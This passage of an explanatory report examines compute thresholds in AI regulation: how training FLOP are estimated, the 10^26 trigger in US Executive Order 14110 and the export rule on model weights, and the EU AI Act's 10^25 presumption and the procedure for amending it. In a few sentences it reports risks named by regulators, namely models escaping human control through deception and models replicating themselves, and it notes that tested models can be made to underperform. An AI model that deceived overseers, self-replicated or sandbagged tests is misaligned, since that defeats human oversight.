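# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and how they can be revised

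## What training compute is and why lawmakers count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in several places have used this number to decide which models should carry extra duties, such as safety testing or reports to a government. The amount above which a law attaches duties to a model or its developer is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

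A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. A single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

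### Totals and speeds

Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), to measure a chip's speed rather than a total number of operations. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's threshold therefore corresponds to about 53,000 A100s running at full speed for one week, or 5,300 for ten weeks.

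Executive Order 14110 used both a total and a speed, which has caused some confusion. It set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running flawlessly at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the model threshold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

No meter on the machine shows the figure, so developers estimate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not state the Commission's position, set out two methods. The hardware method starts from the machines:

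training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Recent large runs mostly last two to four months.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) discloses most of these inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 400 teraFLOP/s. That is roughly 40% of the H100's peak of 989.4 teraFLOP/s, as given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Together the chips performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports would take 67 days of uninterrupted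 running, which is within the usual range.

The parameter method needs no information about chips. For every token the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which costs about two operations per parameter. It then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

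Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The short formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, which relates each token to the others, and that computation grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens and only about 5% used passages of 131,000, so the omission changes the total only slightly. The formula also works for older models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3.

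The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models, where only a small part of the network works on any given token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the smaller figure to estimate the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

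For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which the gap never exceeded a factor of two, though the spread in the newer results suggests that larger gaps are possible. These differences rarely matter, because the EU and California thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but they do matter for models close to a threshold. A model at 9 × 10^24 by one method could easily come out at 1.3 × 10^25 by the other. The study therefore recommends that developers report both figures and that the regulator average them. It would treat a gap of more than tenfold, which is far above the average, as evidence of false reporting.

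The hardware figure covers all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique, and reveals little about the model's design. However, it can't show a regulator how much computation each technique used. The parameter figure can, but it requires disclosing the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers tend to keep secret.

### Why more compute tends to mean a more capable model

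Developers spend heavily on training because of regularities called scaling laws. As training compute rises, a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) falls along a smooth curve. Researchers have observed this curve in past models but have not derived it from first principles. It has held over a very wide range.

Meta's Llama Team used small training runs to choose a model size before committing to the full run. They trained models of different sizes on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the size with the lowest loss at each budget. The best number of training tokens grew roughly with the square root of compute (the fitted exponent was 0.53). Extending the curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then used.

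The team also tried to forecast test scores by relating compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers, and then relating that probability to the score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the actual score, although it extrapolated almost four orders of magnitude in compute beyond the small models. This is good evidence, but only for one company's training recipe and one test, on which most strong models score above 96%.

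The relation between compute and capability is looser across companies and training methods. Compute only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks, and Erben and colleagues do not consider it a reliable guide to any single task. They also point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developer used about a fifth of the model's training compute on the later stages, which improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest. Compute is linked to risk even less directly. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The danger of a given capability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, which an operation count does not measure.

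### Four reasons for counting it anyway

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The fuller case for using it has four parts.

The first reason lawmakers count training compute is that it is loosely linked to capability. This link also makes a threshold harder to evade, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model.

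The second reason is timing. A developer budgets a large run in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it knows one to three weeks before the main training starts that the model will cross a given threshold. Capability tests can't begin until there is a model to test, and a developer can make the model underperform on them.

Third, outsiders can check the figure. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, at least for billing, and they can do this without seeing the model. The check is weaker when the developer owns its data centre or splits the work among several providers.

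Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per H100 per hour, which they call optimistic. At the speed Meta's chips reached in practice, the same price gives about $12.5 million for 10^25. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments. A fixed threshold also protects smaller developers less over time, because the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles roughly every two years, by an estimate they cite.

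Lennart Heim is an author of both studies that make this case at length, so their agreement should count for less than two independent opinions. The best-known critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argued in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues answer the second point with a method for choosing a number, but they do not defend either of the existing ones. Much of the disagreement shrinks if crossing a threshold only starts an inquiry. Heim and Koessler want it to trigger notification and testing, with the developer's further obligations based on the test results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise accepts compute thresholds for identifying models that need scrutiny but rejects them as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions.

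### Two jobs for one number

A compute threshold can serve two purposes. One is to cover the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do, because nobody has seen their abilities before. The other is to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, however old or common such models have become.

When a law passes, a single compute threshold can both sit just below the largest training runs and mark a fixed level of capability. Over time, these two purposes require different thresholds. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold meant to stay just below the leading models has to rise at about that pace. Meanwhile, developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed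 capability has to fall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest runs grow fourfold each year while better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 would have to be 1.6 × 10^26 for the first purpose and 2.5 × 10^24 for the second, a 64-fold difference, and leaving it at 10^25 would serve neither purpose.

Raising the threshold exempts models that can still do everything that worried lawmakers a few years earlier. Lowering it brings in many more developers. It also covers old models that used the same compute less efficiently and are less capable, unless the law adds a cut-off date. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer to aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models and deal with dangerous smaller ones by other legal means.

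A legislature that cares only about danger can also have reasons to raise the threshold. Experience may show that models just above it are harmless, or society may learn to cope with what they can do. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should come down. Cheaper chips do not change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do, but they let more developers afford to train one. A regulator that raises the threshold to keep its workload manageable accepts more risk in exchange.

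### How the number in a law can change

In this report, a revision power is the legal authority to change a threshold's number and the procedure for doing so. A threshold, or its practical effect, can change in six ways.

1. New legislation. The legislature replaces its own number. Where a statute gives nobody else the authority, this is the only way to move the figure itself. A legislature can also drop compute for another measure, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, urge policymakers to plan for that as well as for new values.
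2. A delegated act. In the EU, a law can authorise the European Commission to change its non-essential parts, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council. Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission this power over the 10^25 figure.
3. An agency rule. A government department sets the number under instructions from above. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other departments, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis".
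4. Official guidance. A regulator explains how to count, for instance whether the computation spent on generating artificial training data belongs in the total. The figure in the law stays where it was, but a model can cross it overnight.
5. Designation or exemption of a single model. Under the AI Act the Commission can place a model below the line under the stricter rules if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.
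6. Repeal. The number disappears along with the act that contained it. Executive Order 14110 ended this way, and by June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were already referring to it as "since-rescinded".

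## The 10^26 reporting trigger in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 set the order's compute thresholds and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the most powerful models.

### Who had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks,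 and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition.

Nobody can check most of this before a model exists. Section 4.2 therefore used operation counts as a stand-in until the Secretary set other conditions:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
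- any computing cluster in a single data centre whose machines share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and whose theoretical peak is 10^20 operations per second.

The threshold counted integer operations as well as FLOP, so a developer could not lower the total by doing part of the arithmetic on whole numbers.

Meeting either the model threshold or the cluster threshold was enough to require a report. To reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, a company would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's cluster was therefore far too small to require a report. But at the speed it reached in practice, it could have passed 10^26 operations in about 175 days, and the model would then have had to be reported.

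The biological trigger, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower. The same cluster could reach it in a little over four hours, and the run would cost about $70,000 at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler use. Section 4.2 does not explain the lower number, but section 4.4 shows the concern behind it: Biden ordered a National Academies study of biosecurity risks, including those from models trained on biological data. The trigger fits poorly with the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on protein sequences is hardly "trained on broad data", and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. On a strict reading of the definition, companies would not have had to report many of the models that the trigger was meant to cover.

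### What companies had to disclose

A company above the model trigger had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm.

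The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The order did not require them to run such tests in the meantime. Owners of large clusters had to report only the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power.

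Section 4.2 also uses the 10^26 figure in a plan to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. A model was covered only if it both took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the size described above. Biden based this part on emergency economic powers rather than on the law behind the main reporting duty.

### A defence-supply law as the legal basis

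The main reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and defence industry surveys, set out the legal argument in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed a permanent reporting rule. The Act allows the president to demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had passed this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the Bureau.

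The Bureau still had to connect AI safety reports to defence supply. Its argument began with products that already contain AI, such as military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of them, and foreign governments were working to build such models into their own forces. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing these models and whether it should act to encourage more companies to do so. It also needed safety test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, a poorly protected one could be sabotaged or manipulated, and the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

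The argument fits counts of companies and clusters best, and is more of a stretch for self-replication test results. It also explains why the order required so little of model developers. The Bureau relied on a power to collect information, and nothing in section 4.2(a) requires a company to delay a model or meet a safety standard.

### Why 10^26?

Section 4.2 does not explain why the threshold is 10^26. The closest official account came ten months later, when the Bureau had to assess whether its proposed rule would burden small businesses. It wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. This compares the threshold with existing models but does not explain how it was chosen.

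The 10^26 trigger is at least consistent with an attempt to cover the next generation of models and exclude the existing one. It was 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. All the operation counts in section 4.2 are round powers of ten, which suggests order-of-magnitude judgements more than calculations. These are inferences from the numbers themselves, however, and they don't answer Sara Hooker's complaint that the threshold lacks a clear scientific basis. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues advises lawmakers to state clearly what outcome they want from a threshold, because that can guide where to set it. Section 4.2 states an aim for the reporting duty as a whole ("safe, reliable, and effective AI") but does not connect it to 10^26.

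It is hard to tell from public records whether any model exceeded the trigger while the order was in force. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds in September 2024, a range that covers both models and computing clusters. By then it had run a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so the range may be wide partly because of secrecy. The Defense Production Act keeps survey answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

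### An interim number and the power to change it

The numerical thresholds in Biden's order were placeholders. Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to set the final "technical conditions" and update them regularly. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence but did not need their consent, and Congress had no role.

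The order gave the Secretary of Commerce very broad power to revise the threshold. It set no upper or lower limit on the number, gave no criteria for changing it, and did not specify whether it should rise or fall. The "technical conditions" the Secretary was to define did not have to be operation counts, so the Secretary could apparently have replaced compute with another measure. The order also set no deadline for defining them. The 90 days applied to the start of reporting, and the interim numbers were to stay until the Secretary defined new ones.

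The 10^26 trigger would have needed review fairly soon. If training compute kept growing four- to five-fold a year, as it has in recent years, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10^26 operations in seven or eight months.

The Bureau issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. A survey collects answers once, but the order required information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine, and in the same document it asked for comments on updated conditions. Comments were due a month later.

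| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Moved to a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
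| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No condition |

The Bureau thus kept the most important number and changed the conditions around it. Requiring a faster network reduces the number of clusters covered, while dropping the single-site condition increases it, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting one tightly connected cluster between two buildings. "Without sparsity" means that the Bureau wanted the ordinary speed figure, not the higher peak speeds that chip makers advertise for a technique that skips calculations involving zeros.

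The proposal's method of counting operations could have mattered more for models near the threshold. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The Bureau specified that each such step counts as two operations, the same convention used to derive the factor of six in the parameter method. A developer that counted each step as one operation could report 7 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 1.4 × 10^26 by the Bureau's count. The proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers).

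Every quarter, companies would have notified the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that they planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know only weeks ahead that a run will cross a threshold, so early notices would often have been rough forecasts.

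The expected paperwork was modest, at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

In its proposal, the Bureau predicted that the number of covered companies would rise as the technology spread, and added that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". Changing the operation count would have that effect only if the count were raised. The Bureau was therefore inclined to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew, keeping the group of reporting companies small.

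AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as still pending, based on a copy from 15 November 2024. The executive order behind the proposal was revoked nine weeks later, and there is no sign that the Bureau issued a final rule before then.

### The revocation

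President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Order 14110 had lasted just under 15 months, and its model trigger stayed at 10^26 throughout.

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished its rule, the quarterly reporting requirement would have been part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and removing it would normally have taken another rule. Without that rule, the Commerce Department had only the president's instruction to collect the reports. The Defense Production Act remained in force, as did the Bureau's authority under a 2012 executive order to conduct industry surveys.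 A later administration could use the same authority to ask AI companies the same questions.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" for early government review. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Order 14110, but describes the oversight as voluntary and short of licensing. The White House does not plan to publish the finished review framework, as Tech Brew reported in *The White House sets open weights free*, so outsiders can't check what part training compute plays in it. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

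### The export rule on model weights

Five days before Trump took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a second measure that used the 10^26 threshold, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, placed controls on the weights of certain AI models. The Bureau issued the framework under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for rules with "the flexibility to be adapted".

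The Bureau chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and competitors may be able to work these out themselves, but producing new weights requires paying for a new training run. A rival that stole the weights would avoid that expense. The Bureau therefore wanted the weights of the most advanced US models stored abroad only under strict security, and it required a licence to send them to any destination.

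The control applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the Bureau chose 10^26 because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. That reasoning justifies counting operations, but it would have supported a threshold of 5 × 10^25 equally well. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a wide exception to the licence requirement let companies headquartered in the US and certain allied countries export their closed weights without a licence, unless the destination was under an arms embargo.

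The line could also move without any official decision. According to *The Parting Blow*, by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model whose weights were already public. The effective line was therefore the higher of 10^26 and the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have left the line at 10^26. If a company had then published a stronger open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models up to that amount would no longer have been controlled. A plausible rationale is that restricting exports of a closed model achieves little when anyone can download an equally powerful one.

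However, the mechanism compared only training operations, so an unusually efficient open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have moved the threshold, even if it outperformed closed models trained with four times as many. Companies also had to work out the current threshold, which depended on another developer's training compute, a figure that developers tend to keep secret. According to ArentFox Schiff, a company in doubt could classify its own model using guidance from the Bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask the Bureau for a ruling.

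The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 May, so its requirements were never applied. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected to burdens on companies and to the treatment of dozens of countries as "second-tier". It did not criticize the 10^26 line or controls on model weights as such.

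Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule was more complicated than revoking Order 14110 because a regulation remains law until another regulation removes it. The Bureau therefore announced that it would publish a formal rescission and later a replacement. In the meantime, Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The federal regulatory agenda for spring 2025 lists it under the new title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", and the Federal Register's record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule still linked to that entry in July 2026. The entry shows that the Bureau planned to rescind the rule but does not prove that the rescission was completed. For companies, the difference between an unenforced rule and a rescinded one has been small. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the measure as defunct.

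### Easy to update, easy to abolish

Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce more freedom to change a compute threshold than a legislature is likely to grant. The Secretary could have set any number at any time after consulting four other officials. Yet the Bureau took more than ten months to propose new conditions, and it kept 10^26 for models. A president later abolished the number with a single signature, but California's SB 53 and other state laws still use it.

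The threshold was easy to update and the reporting duty easy to abolish because both existed only by presidential instruction. The export rule had a firmer legal basis in a statute, but that statute let the Bureau decide whether to control model weights, and the Bureau could reverse its decision under a new president. A legislature can avoid this by writing the duty into the statute and letting an agency set only the threshold. The agency can then keep the threshold current but cannot repeal the duty.

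## The 10^25 presumption in the EU AI Act and the power to amend it

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the figure of 10^25 into the AI Act itself, so no single official can remove it by signing an order, as President Trump did with the threshold in Order 14110. Parliament and the Council also gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change the figure, and worded that power partly as a duty.

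The Act uses the figure to classify general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The main duties of all providers are to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and sabotage. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

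### Two ways into the stricter class

Article 51 sets out two ways a model can become a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026.

One way is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission writes that it does not interpret the phrase as a fixed level of capability. The Act's definition therefore serves the first of the two purposes a compute threshold can have, which is to cover the leading models of the day.

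The other way is a decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. This is called designation.

Under the first route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The presumption holds unless the provider rebuts it.

In principle, a model below 10^25 could also qualify by the first route if tests showed that it matched the best models, but the Commission must first specify those tests in a delegated act. Until it does, the guidelines require a provider to notify only if its model crosses 10^25 or if it heavily modifies a model already in the class. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations equalled the leading models, its developer would not have to report it. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

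### Where the number came from

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. The two-tier system and its compute threshold came out of the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. These ended in a political agreement in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed an executive order with a threshold ten times higher. The Commission said at the time that its threshold captured the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini.

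This explanation gives the threshold's purpose, but 8 × 10^24 might have served it just as well. The Act gives no calculation for 10^25 either. The nearest thing to official reasoning is on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page (a recital is a non-binding introductory passage that helps to interpret a law). There, lawmakers call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and ask for an "initial threshold" to "be adjusted over time", so they evidently did not expect 10^25 to last.

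When the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a freely downloadable model already exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in July, and its training used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

### Notification

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*).

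A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. The second condition matters because a model can cross the threshold early in training. At the speed Meta's chips sustained, Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 operations about 17 days into a 67-day run. If the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive when training was nearly half finished. According to Recital 112, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, developers allocate the computing power for a large run in advance. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep counting during and after training, because further development can push a model over the threshold later.

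The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and explains how the provider reached it. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Rebuttal by the provider

In its notice, a provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof.

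A provider can argue that a model above the 10^25 threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. To support this, it should submit test scores or, before training has finished, forecasts of them, for example from scaling curves like the ones Meta fitted for Llama. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 starts from a better position than one at 10^26.

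The provider can instead concede the capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk. The Commission has narrowed this option considerably by not accepting existing or planned safety measures as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. It is hard to see how a provider could succeed with this argument.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must show it a draft decision and hear its reply. The stricter duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

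The argument from capabilities gets easier to win as the leading models improve. If the largest training runs grow four- to five-fold a year, today's largest run will be between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years. A company that trains a new model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations at that point could plausibly show that the model is far from the most advanced. Rebuttal can thus partly substitute for raising the threshold, but it requires a filing for every model and a decision by the Commission on each.

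The Act lets a provider argue "with its notification" that its model should not be classed as having systemic risk, and the Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. If rivals later overtake a model that was among the leaders when its provider notified the Commission, the Act provides no express way to remove it from the class. Article 52 offers later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated as equivalent to the leaders.

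### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, and it must give its reasons.

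The Commission must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* page reproduces them, are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the amount of training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- the types of input and output, such as text.

The remaining criteria concern what the model can do and how many people use it. The European Commission lists capability tests, scalability, access to tools and the number of users. Annex XIII also presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

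No single criterion is decisive, and under Recital 111 the decision should rest on an overall assessment. Reach is the least technical criterion and could matter most for small models, because the Act allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equal to those of the leading models. A middling model that thousands of companies have built into their products could qualify, even though its training compute would not identify it. How to measure reach is unsettled, so the Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study on it, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

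When the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties start once the Commission informs it of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can still designate the model, but the duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify.

A provider whose model was designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask the Commission for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

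### The power to amend the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds, and adding benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might make this necessary.

The procedure is in Article 97, which the European Commission's *Article 97* page gives in its current form. To change 10^25, the Commission goes through these steps:

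1. It consults experts whom each member state has designated. It has to hear them but does not need their consent.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

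The procedure is much lighter than new legislation, which requires Parliament and the Council to agree on a text. Here they can only accept or refuse the Commission's text. Refusing is also fairly hard, because under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs all delegated acts, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

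The amendment procedure is still slower than the one in Biden's order. At the recent pace of growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would roughly double between the day the Commission adopted a new threshold and the day it took effect, if the objection period lasted the full six months. To keep the threshold level with the leading models, the Commission would have to set it above the compute they used at the time of adoption.

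The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, which for the first period means by about May 2029. The Commission must report to them on its use of the power nine months before the end, around the start of November 2028.

Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but existing delegated acts stay in force. If Parliament failed to block a new threshold of 10^26 in time and then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislators passed an amendment themselves.

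### How far the duty binds

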